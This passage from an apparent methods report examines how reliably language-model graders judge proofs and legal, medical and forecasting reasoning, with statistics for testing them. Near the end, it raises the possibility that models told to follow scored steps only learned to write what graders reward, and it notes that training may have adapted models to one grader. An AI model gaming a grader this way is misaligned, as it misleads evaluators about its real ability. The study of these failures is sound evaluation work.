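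After eight runs with GPT-5.4 mini, both the modular method and direct grading missed roughly 40% of the known errors. The modular method found more of them and raised fewer objections that matched no known error, but both methods raised several of these objections per paper. Authors don't necessarily know about or mention every error, so some of these objections may have been correct, and the measured precision is a lower bound.

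The reported share of errors found may be too high. An objection counted as a match if it concerned anything in the faulty result or its proof, even if it described a different problem. If an author had corrected one line of a long proof, a grader could get credit for a mistaken complaint about another line. In a separate test on 35 papers, counting only objections that named the same result widened the modular method's lead over direct grading.

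The known errors also vary in importance. One author reported minor corrections to a theorem and a lemma. Another wrote that the proof of a lemma was wrong and that they no longer knew whether the paper's main result was true. A grader that found every minor error but missed every serious one could have respectable recall and still be of little use to a referee.

The modular method costs about ten times as much as direct grading. Eight modular runs on one paper cost around $7.70, while eight direct runs cost about 75 cents. A user could run direct grading eighty times for the same money, but Barkallah and colleagues argue that the extra runs would not match the modular method's balance of precision and recall. On First Proof solutions, extra direct runs found almost no further errors, which supports their argument.

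The test on those solutions is more demanding because a grader has to identify the referees' actual objection, not just its location. GPT-5.5 did the grading and could search the web. Both methods had to look up each cited theorem and check its conditions one by one. These are the results of a single run:

| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Modular | 66% | 77% |
| Direct | 54% | 76% |

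The modular method found about 16 of the 24 known errors and direct grading found about 13, a difference of only about three errors. The test contains 13 flawed solutions and only 3 correct ones, which is too few correct solutions to estimate how often either method rejects a sound proof. The team left out one of the four AI systems because its proofs contained so many errors. It also kept only solutions on which the referees agreed, so the remaining errors may be easier to recognise than average.

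To save money, the team also rewrote each proof only once and reused that version for every run. If the rewriting removed an error, repeating the module checks would not reveal it.

GPT-5.5 graded the solutions, compiled the list of known errors from the referees' reports, and decided which of the graders' objections matched that list. The researchers checked eight of the matches that GPT-5.5 had credited to the modular method and disagreed with two. If a quarter of the method's 16 credited errors were wrong matches, its recall would fall from 66% to about 50%. Direct grading might lose a similar share, but the researchers did not report checking direct grading's matches. Eight cases are too few to estimate the error rate precisely, and it could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 65%.

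## Reasoning in law, medicine and other fields without formal proof

In law, medicine and forecasting, conclusions rarely follow from the facts with certainty, and two careful experts can disagree without either having made a mistake. A counterexample can seldom settle their dispute, as it often can when mathematical referees disagree about a lemma. Graders in these fields therefore need a different standard of soundness, and their agreement with an expert is harder to interpret.

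### What takes the place of a valid inference

Suppose a park fines anyone who brings in a vehicle, and a man rides through it on an electric scooter. A lawyer argues:

1. He owes the fine if he brought a vehicle into the park.
2. A vehicle is any machine that carries people under its own power.
3. The scooter has a motor and carried him.
4. He therefore owes the fine.

German law students learn to write in this pattern, called *subsumption*. They state the rule, define its terms, match the facts to the definition and conclude. The conclusion follows as strictly as in a proof if the first three steps hold, but the definition in step 2 has no proof. Another lawyer could reply that the ban is meant to protect walkers from fast, heavy traffic, so it doesn't cover a scooter at walking pace.

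A grader must first check whether the lawyer used the relevant facts. The scooter's speed may matter, but its colour does not. If a witness says the motor was off but camera footage suggests it was on, the grader must weigh the two against each other. Any court decision the lawyer cites must exist, apply in that place and decide the point in question. The definition must be one that a competent lawyer could defend, even if the grader prefers another.

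A shadow on an X-ray may fit several diseases, so a doctor has to weigh it against other findings. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance may have reasoned well even if the event doesn't happen.

A grader and a lawyer may disagree about the scooter without either being wrong, whereas if a grader and a mathematician disagree about whether a lemma is true, one of them is wrong. Mathematicians do, however, differ over what needs proof. A grader may also match one lawyer closely only because it shares that lawyer's preferences, so it is fairer to compare the grader's marks with the range of marks given by several experts.

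### How far apart the reviewers are

In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison for German law. They collected 45 answers to 15 new exam cases. For each case, one answer came from a person working without AI, one from a person who could use language models, and one from a model alone. Three reviewers marked each answer out of 100 without knowing who had written it.

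The rubric has ten parts. The correct result earns up to 20 points, while legal knowledge and matching the facts to the definitions earn up to 15 each. Terminology and formal correctness together earn only 5. The model grader, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, used the same rubric and received a reference solution.

The highest and lowest of the three marks for an answer differed by 23.9 points on average. For example, an answer might receive 38, 50 and 62. The pass mark is 50, so one reviewer would fail it and two would pass it.

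Nagl and colleagues compare this spread with a 2024 study by Hufeld, in which 23 graders marked 15 beginners' law exams on Germany's 0–18 scale. The highest and lowest marks for an answer were 6.47 points apart on average, against 5.2 in *BenGER*. But this gap grows with the number of graders. If marks follow a normal distribution, these gaps imply standard deviations of about 1.7 points in Hufeld's study and about 3.1 in *BenGER*. The *BenGER* reviewers therefore seem to have disagreed nearly twice as much, though they marked harder cases.

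The model's marks differed from the reviewers' average by 10.8 raw points on average, with almost no overall tendency to be too high or too low. Its pass-or-fail verdicts had a kappa of 0.60 with the reviewers'. The reviewers' spread and the published reliability of their averages (0.84) allow a rough estimate of how other graders would have done:

| Grader | Average distance from the mean of three reviewers |
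|---|---|
| Gives every answer the same mark | about 16 points |
| Another human reviewer | about 13 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini, as measured | 10.8 points |
| Gives the average mark of a very large panel | about 6.5 points |

On these figures, the model is a usable grader. It was probably closer to the panel's average than another reviewer would have been, and even an ideal grader would have been several points away. For human-written answers, GPT-5.4-mini and one other model also passed a formal test of whether they could replace a reviewer, but only five reviewers took part.

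The same figures could come from a loose standard. If reviewers score an answer 38, 50 and 62, the model's score is within their range whether it fails the answer with 45 or passes it with 55.

A grader can also come close to the reviewers' average marks without following the argument. METEOR, a program that measures how many words an answer shares with the reference solution, had a correlation of about 0.72 with those marks. The model's was 0.76, and another reviewer's would be about 0.73 by the same rough estimate. METEOR hardly distinguishes "the scooter is a vehicle" from "the scooter is not a vehicle". It probably does well because good German exam answers cite the same provisions and use the same set phrases. The model may well do more than count words, but its correlation with overall marks is weak evidence of that.

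Answers on which the reviewers agreed would be a better test. If the model's marks were much closer to theirs on those answers, its disagreement with them elsewhere would probably reflect real room for differing judgments in the law. If its marks were just as far off, the wide spread in the reviewers' marks would be making the model's mistakes hard to see.

Agreement was also lower on answers written by models, with a correlation of 0.64. For the part of the rubric about the correct result, the correlation was 0.76 on human answers and 0.62 on model answers. The lower figures are the relevant ones for grading a model's legal reasoning.

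An answer can also pass without a sound argument. It could lose all 15 points for matching facts to definitions and still pass easily if the grader gave it good marks elsewhere. The instructions are meant to prevent this by giving no credit for mere buzzwords, but the kappa of 0.60 still measures only agreement on whether answers pass the exam.

### Splitting the judgement into yes-or-no criteria

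Organisers can leave less to a reviewer's discretion by asking many small questions rather than a single large one. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 professionals wrote 1,100 tasks in law and finance, each with 10 to 30 criteria. Each criterion covers one point that a grader can answer with yes or no. Criteria have weights from −10 to 10, with negative weights for faults such as discussing an irrelevant tax provision.

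On 101 of the tasks, two experts and three models judged which criteria two model-written answers met. The table also gives *macro F1*, which averages the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" verdicts:

| Grader | Kappa with experts | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |

The two better models are slightly ahead of the experts on kappa and slightly behind on F1, which is best read as a tie.

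A model that agrees with two experts as often as they agree with each other can still make clear mistakes. If half the verdicts are "yes", a kappa of 0.6 means 80% agreement, so out of 100 criteria the experts agree on 80 and disagree on 20. On each of those 20, any answer the model gives matches exactly one expert, which gives it an average of 10 agreements with each. To match the experts' rate, it needs only 70 more agreements from the 80 settled criteria, those on which the experts agree. It can therefore contradict both experts on one settled criterion in eight. This is a reason to report results on the settled criteria separately, but not to prefer human graders, since a third expert with the same rate of agreement would contradict the other two just as often.

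Splitting the judgement should raise agreement because narrow questions leave less to interpret. The weights are fixed in advance, so graders can't disagree about how serious a fault is. Some of the remaining disagreements cancel out in the total. If two graders disagree on one in five of 16 equally weighted criteria, and each disagreement is equally likely to go in either direction, their totals differ by about 9 points out of 100 on average. Neither *BenGER* nor *PRBench* marked the same answers both with and without splitting the judgement, so the size of the gain is unknown.

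The connection between the steps can get lost, however. Suppose the criteria for the scooter case are that the answer mentions the ban, defines "vehicle", notes that the scooter has a motor and concludes that the man owes the fine. Now consider this answer:

"The park bans vehicles. A vehicle is any machine that carries people under its own power. The scooter has a motor. The man owes the fine because he was rude to the attendant."

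It meets all four criteria and gets full marks, although its conclusion is unrelated to its first three sentences. The rubric's writer could add a criterion that the fine must follow from the definition, and *PRBench* does have a category for applying the law to the facts. But such criteria cover only the connections the writer thought of. Even then, an answer with a broken connection loses only the points for that criterion, although its whole argument fails.

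Fixed criteria can also penalise a sound argument. The second lawyer, who reads the ban as protecting walkers, loses the points for the conclusion even if experts would find her view defensible.

### What the smaller checks could have detected

Other projects have validated their graders with less evidence. *Breaking Failure Cascades* (Jung, Jeong et al., 2026) trained models to answer questions about medical images such as X-rays and pathology slides, and used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to grade their reasoning sentence by sentence. To check the grades, one medical student independently graded 355 sentences from 100 answers. The student and GPT-5-mini agreed on 84.8% of the sentences, with a kappa of 0.709.

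That is higher than the experts' kappa in *PRBench*, but the student and the model applied a generous rule. A sentence counted as valid if it was consistent with a reference explanation or contributed to the known answer, and naming the answer was enough to contribute. If the answer is a collapsed lung, "the heart is enlarged, so the lung has collapsed" would count as valid, although an enlarged heart is no evidence of a collapsed lung. Grading each sentence by this rule therefore has the same weakness as checking only the final answer, because bad reasoning can pass if the answer is right. Two graders who follow the rule will both pass the sentence about the heart, and this will count as agreement.

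The check could have exposed a grader that misapplied the rule, but not a fault in the rule itself. Because it involved only one student, it also can't show how much two physicians would differ, so there is no human figure to compare with the 0.709.

Jung and colleagues used GPT-5-mini's grades in training as well. Among answers with an invalid step, the share whose first invalid step came early fell from 58.6% before training to 13.4% after it, as graded by GPT-5-mini. The share fell from 52.3% to 19.4% with GPT-5.4 as the grader, and from 54.8% to 16.7% with Claude Haiku 4.5. These two graders' results confirm the improvement but show a smaller one, perhaps because training had partly adapted the models to the way GPT-5-mini grades.

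In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025), models estimated the probability of future events, such as a team winning a championship. A model grader then scored their written reasoning from 1 to 5 on how well they chose sources, drew evidence from those sources, combined the evidence, matched the probability to the reasoning, and handled uncertainty. In a blinded check of 170 forecasts, human raters' scores differed from the grader's by less than half a point on average.

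A limit of half a point is easy to meet on such a short scale. If people gave 40% of the forecasts a 3 and the rest a 4, a grader that always answered 4 would be off by only 0.4 on average and never by more than one point. In the published results, most of the average marks fall between 3 and 4. The check could have detected a grader that was far too harsh or lenient, but could hardly have detected one that gave marks in this range without reading the argument.

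The real grader gave the models different average marks, ranging from 2.68 to 3.88. Forecasting also provides an outside check that law lacks, because forecasts can be compared with what happened. Of the five models Yang and colleagues compared, GPT-5 had the best reasoning marks and the most accurate forecasts, and Llama 4 Scout had the worst of both. But the two rankings did not always match, since Gemini 2.5 Flash came second for reasoning and fourth for accuracy.

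In law, the reasons for a decision matter as well as its outcome. Legal scholars call this requirement *reasoned elaboration*. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning and Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Effects in Large Language Models*, tested the reasoning of 19 models on Chinese insider-trading cases. DeepSeek-R1 graded each analysis A if it was complete and rigorous, B if it was reasonable but had gaps, or C if it was disorganised or legally wrong. Legal experts also graded 380 of the analyses, 20 from each model, and DeepSeek-R1's grades matched theirs on about 88%.

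The models' average scores ranged from 15 to 95 out of 100, so many of the 380 grades were probably easy. The check would have exposed a grader that couldn't tell a muddled analysis from an orderly one, but it is much less informative about polished analyses, where a grader is most likely to miss a flaw. DeepSeek-R1 gave its own 20 analyses the highest average, 94.8. If the experts had disputed half of those grades, overall agreement would have fallen by less than three percentage points.

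Yu and colleagues also measured what share of the elements in an expert breakdown of the official decision appeared in each analysis, and the results give some reason for doubt. DeepSeek-R1's analyses contained 65.8% of the elements. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest share, 72.5%, but the grader gave it only 69.7. The two measures tended to rise together across models, and an analysis can omit an element because it takes another defensible route. Still, an analysis graded A may lack elements that the experts considered necessary.

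### Comparing groups and judging one argument

The case for model graders is strongest when the aim is to compare groups of answers. Nagl and colleagues had 12 models answer up to 581 published exam cases, which produced nearly 7,000 answers. Three human reviews of each would have meant about 21,000 readings. On the new cases, the rankings from five other graders each correlated with GPT-5.4-mini's at 0.92 or more. AI help raised people's marks by an estimated 15.7 points under GPT-5.4-mini's grading, and by about 14 points under blind reviewers' grading of a smaller set.

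There is also a good case for using language models to grade individual answers. In practice, the alternative is often a single human reviewer, and marks vary greatly between reviewers. A model whose marks are closer to a panel's average than a single reviewer's may be fairer to the person who wrote the answer. Where several views are defensible, it would also make little sense to require a model to agree with experts more than they agree with each other.

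But these studies tested overall marks, separate criteria and single sentences. They didn't test whether a grader notices when correct parts fail to support the conclusion. In *BenGER*, the model's marks for matching facts to definitions were closely correlated with its marks for the result. The model's marks alone don't show whether good reasoning led to good results or whether a correct result led the model to mark the reasoning more generously.

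These studies only partly test whether graders can judge an answer's use of authority. GPT-5.4-mini gave low marks to some well-organised answers that argued from the wrong legal provisions, but it had a reference solution showing which provisions were right. The medical grader also had a reference explanation, and the *PRBench* graders had criteria that experts wrote for the task, but a client with a new legal question has neither a reference solution nor expert criteria.

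None of the agreement figures measures the false acceptance rate for unsound arguments. To estimate that rate, researchers would need arguments that experts agree are indefensible. Ideally, some of these would contain only sentences that are acceptable by themselves, as in the answer about the rude scooter rider.

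## Testing a grader before relying on it

A published error rate belongs to one grader, one prompt and one collection of arguments, so it doesn't tell a journal or a law school what to expect on its own material. To find out, the user has to test the grader on a sample of that material, in seven steps:

1. State the decision that the grades will support.
2. Fix the highest tolerable false acceptance and false rejection rates before seeing any results.
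3. Draw the sample at random from the texts that the grader will mark, leaving out any that someone has used to tune the prompt.
4. Have at least two experts label the sample blind, without seeing the grader's verdicts.
5. Run the grader with fixed settings and report both error rates, overall and by field, length and author.
6. Run it again on the same texts to see how often its verdicts change.
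7. Repeat the test when the solver, the grader or the prompt changes.

The error rates a team can tolerate depend on the decision it will use the grader to make. Suppose a team wants to publish every proof that the grader passes, and can accept one flawed proof in every fifty published. Out of 1,000 proofs, 677 are sound, as in *QEDBENCH*, and the grader wrongly rejects a tenth of those, so it passes 609. At most 12 of the 323 flawed proofs can then pass, which means a false acceptance rate of no more than 3.7%. If the team only wanted to choose which proofs an expert should read first, it could tolerate a much higher rate. Setting the limit before testing the grader keeps the team from relaxing it to fit the measured rate.

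Experts often want to recheck the cases where the grader disagreed with them, and they may well find mistakes of their own. But if they recheck only those cases, every pass-or-fail label they change will then match the grader's verdict. They should also recheck a random sample of the cases where they and the grader agreed.

### How many flawed proofs the test needs

Only flawed chains provide information about the false acceptance rate. If a grader accepts a share *p* of *n* independent flawed proofs, the 95% margin of error is roughly

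1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If a grader accepts 38 of 100 flawed proofs, the margin of error is 9.5 percentage points, so its true acceptance rate for such proofs could plausibly be anywhere from 28.5% to 47.5%.

Experts have to label sound proofs as well as flawed ones, because nobody knows in advance which are which. About a third of the proofs that Gonzalez and colleagues collected were flawed, and at that rate, finding 100 flawed proofs takes about 310 labels. At the group's average of 46 minutes per proof, this would take roughly 240 expert hours. Labelling every step would take 775 hours at the 2.5 hours per solution that Pandit and colleagues needed. Halving the margin of error requires four times as many proofs, or about 950 hours even at the faster rate.

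The same 310 labels cover about 210 sound proofs, which can be used to estimate the false rejection rate without more labeling. If the grader wrongly rejects 9% of them, the margin of error is just under 4 percentage points.

The formula fails when the grader makes no mistakes, because it then gives a margin of zero. A grader with a false acceptance rate of *p* has a probability of (1 − *p*)ⁿ of accepting none of *n* flawed proofs. If the rate is 5% and there are 60 flawed proofs, that probability is 4.6%. Accepting none of 60 flawed proofs is therefore reasonable evidence that the grader's rate is below about 5%. For other sample sizes, this upper limit is about 3/*n*.

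Demanding a clean record will turn away many good graders, though. Each rule in this table provides about the same assurance that the false acceptance rate is below 5%, but the larger samples leave room for a few mistakes:

| Flawed proofs | Acceptances allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 2% | Labels needed | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 30% | 186 | 140 |
| 124 | 2 | 55% | 384 | 290 |
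| 181 | 4 | 70% | 560 | 430 |

Weak solvers produce more flawed proofs, so a team testing a grader on their proofs could have fewer to label. But weak solvers' mistakes may also be more obvious, which would make the grader look better than it is on the proofs that matter. Choosing proofs that another model has already flagged causes the same problem.

Breaking the results down by field leaves few flawed proofs in each. With 100 flawed proofs spread evenly over ten fields, the margin of error for a rate of 38% grows to 30 points in each field. It makes more sense to choose two or three groups beforehand, such as short and long proofs or human-written and machine-written proofs, and to collect enough flawed proofs in each.

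### Several proofs of one problem

The calculations so far assume that each flawed proof is an independent test of the grader, but several proofs of the same problem are not independent tests. In the *QEDBENCH* problem about the isomorphism φ, four of the five solvers relied on the same fact without a valid justification. A grader that fills in this fact for itself will probably pass all four proofs, so testing it on all four reveals little more than testing it on one.

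Statisticians measure the loss with the *design effect*. If there are *m* proofs of each problem, and *r* is the correlation between the grader's errors on two proofs of the same problem, the design effect is

1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

Dividing the number of proofs by the design effect gives the number of independent proofs that would be equally informative. For 100 flawed proofs, five for each of 20 problems:

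| Correlation of errors | Equivalent independent proofs | Margin at 38% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 9.5 points |
| 0.1 | 71 | 11.3 points |
| 0.3 | 45 | 14.1 points |
| 1 | 20 | 21.3 points |

Mao and colleagues collected 16 student answers to each of 14 problems, which is a more extreme case. Even if the correlation within each problem were only 0.1, the 224 answers would give about as much information as 90 independent ones.

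An expert who already knows a problem can usually mark a second proof of it faster, so several proofs per problem may still be worth marking. But the error margins have to account for the grouping. One way to do this is the *bootstrap*, which draws many new samples from the data, allowing repeats, and measures how much the result varies between them. The samples should be made up of whole problems, each with all its proofs, rather than single proofs.

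### Comparing the grader with another expert

Error rates show how often a grader departs from the experts' settled labels, but not whether another expert would have done any better. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed a statistical test for this question, which works as follows:

1. At least three people label the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them, and so does the grader.
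2. The tester sets one person aside and measures, for each item, how closely that person and the grader each agree with the remaining people. For verdicts, this is the share of the remaining people who gave the same verdict. For marks, it depends on the distance from their marks.
3. *G* is the share of items on which the grader agrees with the remaining people at least as well as the excluded person does. *H* is the share on which the excluded person does at least as well as the grader. Ties count towards both.
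4. The grader beats the excluded person if *G* is greater than *H* − ε by more than chance would easily explain.
5. The tester repeats this for each person, with a correction for making several comparisons. The grader passes if its *winning rate*, the share of people it beats, is at least 0.5.

For step 4, the tester calculates

*t* = (*H* − *G* − ε) / (*s*/√*n*)

where *n* is the number of items and *s* is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences. A sufficiently negative *t* counts as a win. With fewer than 30 items, a different significance test is needed.

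The term ε allows for a grader being slightly worse than a person, which a user may accept because the grader is much cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. The value is largest for experts because replacing them saves the most money, so the test is most lenient when the grader is compared with the people who set the highest standard.

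Suppose the grader and one expert have both marked 100 proofs. The expert agrees with her colleagues better than the grader does on 15 proofs, the grader agrees with them better on 7, and the two tie on 78. Then *G* = 0.85, *H* = 0.93 and *s* is about 0.46. With an allowance of 0.2, *t* is −2.6, so the grader wins even though it did worse than the expert. With an allowance of 0.1, *t* is −0.4, so the grader doesn't win.

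For proofs, this allowance can let a grader pass the test without ever finding a flaw. Suppose the grader from the first section, which passes every proof, is tested on 90 sound and 10 flawed proofs, and three experts label all of them correctly. The grader ties with each expert on the sound proofs and loses on the flawed ones, so *H* − *G* is 0.1. With an allowance of 0.2, *t* is −3.3, and the grader beats all three experts, for a winning rate of 1.

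Calderon and colleagues describe a modification for data where one label is much more common than the others. For proofs, the simplest safeguard is to run the test separately on the flawed ones. The test also can't show that the human experts are good enough. If they all miss the same subtle errors, a grader that misses those errors too will pass. The test should supplement the two error rates rather than replace them.

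Results can also differ between parts of one task. When Calderon and colleagues tested models on images of skin lesions, all of them passed on features of colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. The researchers recommend testing each domain separately and reporting how many the grader passes. None of their ten data sets contained proofs or other long arguments, so their finding that models often pass is weak evidence about graders of reasoning.

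The test requires the same people to label many of the same items, which is awkward when each expert marks only proofs in their own field. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It needs at least three human labels per item, but different people can label different items. It repeatedly draws a sample of items with three labels each, replaces one label per item with the grader's, and measures how much the agreement changes. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but works for larger groups.

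The margin depends on how much the people disagree. With panels of three and the default setting, it is a tenth of the disagreement. If human agreement is 0.6, the disagreement is 0.4 and the margin is 0.04, so the test has to show that agreement stays above 0.56 with the grader on the panel. In the earlier example, adding the grader that passes everything would lower agreement from 1 to about 0.47, so the grader would fail.

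Omar and colleagues found that about 100 items are often enough. The models they tested passed in 71 of 201 model and data set combinations (35%). The share rose to 47% when they counted each model's best prompt, but a user who picks the best prompt after seeing the results should confirm it on new items.

### Human and machine authors

Nagl and colleagues applied the alternative annotator test to their graders of German law exams. The main grader, GPT-5.4-mini, passed the test on answers written by people, with a winning rate of 0.60, but failed it on answers written by models, with a winning rate of 0.00.

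Nagl and colleagues ran the test in two ways, and both gave these results. The first compared the grader with the five blind reviewers, using an allowance of 0.15. The second treated the exam case's writer as the single expert and compared the grader with each blind reviewer to see which came closer to the writer's mark. They call the second test's allowance of 0.20 stricter, but a larger allowance makes the test easier to pass.

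They also tested five other graders. This table shows the results against the blind reviewers, with each grader's average distance above or below the reviewers' average mark out of 100:

| Grader | Winning rate, human answers | Winning rate, model answers | Offset, human answers | Offset, model answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −2.1 | +1.4 |
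| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.40 | 0.00 | +0.6 | +6.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.40 | 0.00 | +6.8 | +18.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.20 | 0.00 | +2.1 | +5.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.00 | 0.00 | +8.7 | +16.7 |

No grader passed the test on model-written answers, and five of the six marked them more generously, relative to the reviewers, than they marked human-written ones. GPT-5.4-mini's average mark almost exactly matched the reviewers' for both kinds of answer, but its pass-or-fail verdicts agreed with theirs less on model-written answers (kappa 0.40) than on human-written ones (0.60).

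The samples are too small for firm conclusions. Each reviewer marked between 14 and 21 of the 30 human-written answers and between 7 and 11 of the 15 model-written ones, far fewer than the recommended 50 to 100. The winning rate was 0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.15 to 0.95. Leaving out two answers that another grader had failed to score raised the rate to 0.80.

A smaller sample also makes wins harder, which accounts for some of the fall to 0.00. For the reviewer who marked seven model-written answers, even a perfect record would not have counted as a win unless the grader also beat another reviewer. But a smaller sample doesn't systematically lower *G*, and the average *G* over the five reviewers also fell, from 0.62 to 0.41. GPT-5.4-mini is probably worse at marking model-written answers, but 15 answers are too few to establish by how much.

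Mao and colleagues found the opposite pattern in school mathematics, where all four graders were less accurate on students' work than on models' work. Gemini 3 Pro's mean squared error was 2.96 for students and 1.24 for models, which correspond to typical errors of about 1.7 and 1.1 points.

The two studies differ in too many ways to say what reversed the pattern. They cover different subjects, and the models in the mathematics study were imitating students, while those in the law study were trying to write good exam answers. A grader might find it easier to mark an imitation of a weak student than a fluent argument from the wrong legal provision. A test on one kind of author doesn't show how a grader will do on the other, so anyone relying on a grader needs to test it on the kind of work it will mark, whether that is students' work or a particular model's output.

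### Ranking models and grading single chains

Averaging a grader's scores can partly cancel its errors on single chains, so a grader may rank models well and still be unreliable on any one argument. Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller's *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) measured both ranking and reliability on single arguments in a study of how models plan experiments. Ten models tried to identify the mechanism of a simulated chemical reaction from 20 candidates. In each of five rounds, they chose the starting concentrations for an experiment and saw how well each candidate fitted the results so far.

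Two model graders, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored the reasoning traces from 0 to 2 on several skills. To get full marks for *predictive reasoning*, a model had to predict specifically how its proposed experiment would turn out under different mechanisms. For *experiment design*, the experiment had to test the difference the model had identified. Two researchers with chemistry expertise scored 60 of the traces, six from each model, without knowing which model had written them or how the graders had scored them.

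This table shows the rank correlations, where 1 means that two sets of scores put everything in the same order:

| Skill | Compared across | Two experts | Expert 1 and graders | Expert 2 and graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive reasoning | 10 models | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Predictive reasoning | 60 traces | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Experiment design | 10 models | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Experiment design | 60 traces | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |

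For predictive reasoning, the graders' average scores ranked the models in nearly the same order as the experts' did. On single traces, the graders agreed with the experts much less closely, but about as closely as the experts agreed with each other. For experiment design, the experts agreed with each other on single traces considerably more closely than the graders agreed with either of them.

Averaging alone can produce a gap of this size. Suppose half the variation in single scores comes from real differences between models, a tenth from differences between traces by the same model, and the rest from random errors that the expert and the grader make independently. The correlation across single traces is then 0.60. Averaging six traces per model removes most of the random error and raises the correlation across models to 0.89, although the grader is no better at judging any single trace.

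Grading more traces does not remove systematic errors. If a grader is too generous to one model, a larger sample will only make the wrong ranking more precise. The number of models also limits how much a ranking test can show. With ten models, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.86 runs from 0.46 to 0.99, and scoring many more traces from the same ten would narrow it only partly.

A grader that ranks models well may still give poor pass-or-fail verdicts. The six graders in the study by Nagl and colleagues put the 12 models in nearly the same order. But the share of answers they passed, from the same set, ranged from 58% with Claude Opus 4.7 to 88% with Qwen3.5-397B, so a student's result would depend heavily on which grader was used.

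The test should therefore match the decision the grader will be used for. A user who wants to rank models needs expert scores for enough models, while a user who wants to grade single chains needs the grader's error rates on single chains. If the grader will pick the best of several attempts, the user can have experts mark the attempts it picks, as in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*.

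The sample also has to include enough bad work. In the study by Kuroki and colleagues, both graders gave full marks for predictive reasoning to 17 of the 48 traces that neither of them had written, but gave 0 to only three. They never both gave 0 for experiment design. The experts' scores therefore support the graders' high marks, but can't show whether the graders recognise a bad experimental design.

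### Rejecting for the right reason

A grader can reject a flawed proof by objecting to a correct step, as GPT-5 may have done with some of the *Hard2Verify* solutions. Such a rejection counts as a success in the false acceptance rate, so a low rate can hide a serious weakness.

Suppose a grader finds the real error in half of all flawed proofs and also raises groundless objections to 30% of proofs, sound or flawed. Of the flawed proofs, it rejects the 50% whose error it finds and 30% of the rest, or 65% in total, so its false acceptance rate is 35%. If someone improves the prompt so that groundless objections fall to 5%, the false acceptance rate rises to 47.5%, even though the grader finds real errors just as often, because it now rejects fewer flawed proofs by accident.

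To measure that ability, the experts have to record the fatal error in each flawed proof along with their verdict. Gonzalez and colleagues had their experts mark where the errors were, so their collection could support such a test. Someone then compares each of the grader's rejections with the expert's record and sorts it into one of three groups:

- The grader described the same error.
- It described a different error, and an expert confirms that it is real and serious.
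- Its objection is groundless or concerns something harmless.

Only the rejections in the last group are accidental. The other two groups contain the flawed proofs that the grader rejected for a good reason. Users should see what share of all flawed proofs these make up, alongside the false acceptance rate.

The comparison has to cover what the objection says, since an objection can concern the right lemma and still be mistaken. A person should do the comparison, or at least check a good part of it, because a model can approve wrong matches, as Barkallah and colleagues found with GPT-5.5.

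Another test is to have an expert correct the known error, change nothing else, and give the new version to the grader. In the tank argument, the repaired step would divide 16 and 64 by 16 instead of striking out the 6. A grader that rejected the original because of the strike-out should pass the new version. If it still rejects the argument, it probably rejected the original for some other reason. This test works best for local errors, because a proof with a false central claim may have no small repair.

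### Repeat runs and new versions

A grader can give the same text different marks. Nagl and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini three times on each model-written answer, and its marks for the same answer had a standard deviation of 3.45 points out of 100. This variation is small compared with the reviewers' disagreements, but it matters near the pass mark of 50. If an answer's marks average 52 and vary by that much, it will fail in about 28% of runs.

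A user can reduce this variation by turning off the randomness in the model's output, as Gonzalez and colleagues did. The verdict on a borderline proof may still depend on trivial details, such as the layout of a formula or the wording of an instruction. Regrading the same proofs after a few such changes tests repeatability better than rerunning an identical prompt.

When the grader or its prompt changes, the old labels remain usable, so a new test takes almost no expert time. Running both versions on the same proofs also makes the comparison more sensitive. Suppose that, of 100 flawed proofs, the new version accepts 12 that the old one rejected and rejects 3 that the old one accepted. The new version's false acceptance rate is nine points higher, which is less than the margin of error for either version alone. But if the two versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to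 3 would occur only about 3.5% of the time.

A company may update a model and keep its name, so a grader can change without the user's knowledge. Nagl and colleagues recorded the model's name and the date of each run because the services they used did not return an exact version number. Regularly running the grader on a private set of labelled proofs would reveal a change in its behaviour. Anyone who uses those proofs to improve the prompt has to replace them.

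A new solver takes more work, because its mistakes may be of a different kind and experts have to label a new sample. The same applies when an existing solver gets new instructions. Kuroki and colleagues explicitly told nine of their models to follow the steps that the graders were scoring. The average score for predictive reasoning rose for all nine, but the share of mechanisms they identified correctly changed by −5.5 to +4.5 points, and none of these changes was clearly different from zero.

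The models may have reasoned better without choosing better experiments, or they may only have learned to write what the graders rewarded. The experts' scores can't show which explanation is right, because the experts read only traces written under the original instructions.

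## Using an imperfect grader

Testing a grader shows how often it accepts unsound proofs and how often it rejects sound ones. To estimate how likely an accepted proof is to be sound, a team also needs to know what share of the submitted proofs are sound.

### What one acceptance is worth

Suppose a grader accepts 90% of sound proofs and 20% of flawed ones, and it grades 1,000 proofs. If 200 of them are sound, the grader accepts 180 of those and 160 of the 800 flawed ones, so 53% of the accepted proofs are sound. If only 20 are sound, it accepts 18 of those and 196 of the 980 flawed ones, so only 8% of the accepted proofs are sound.

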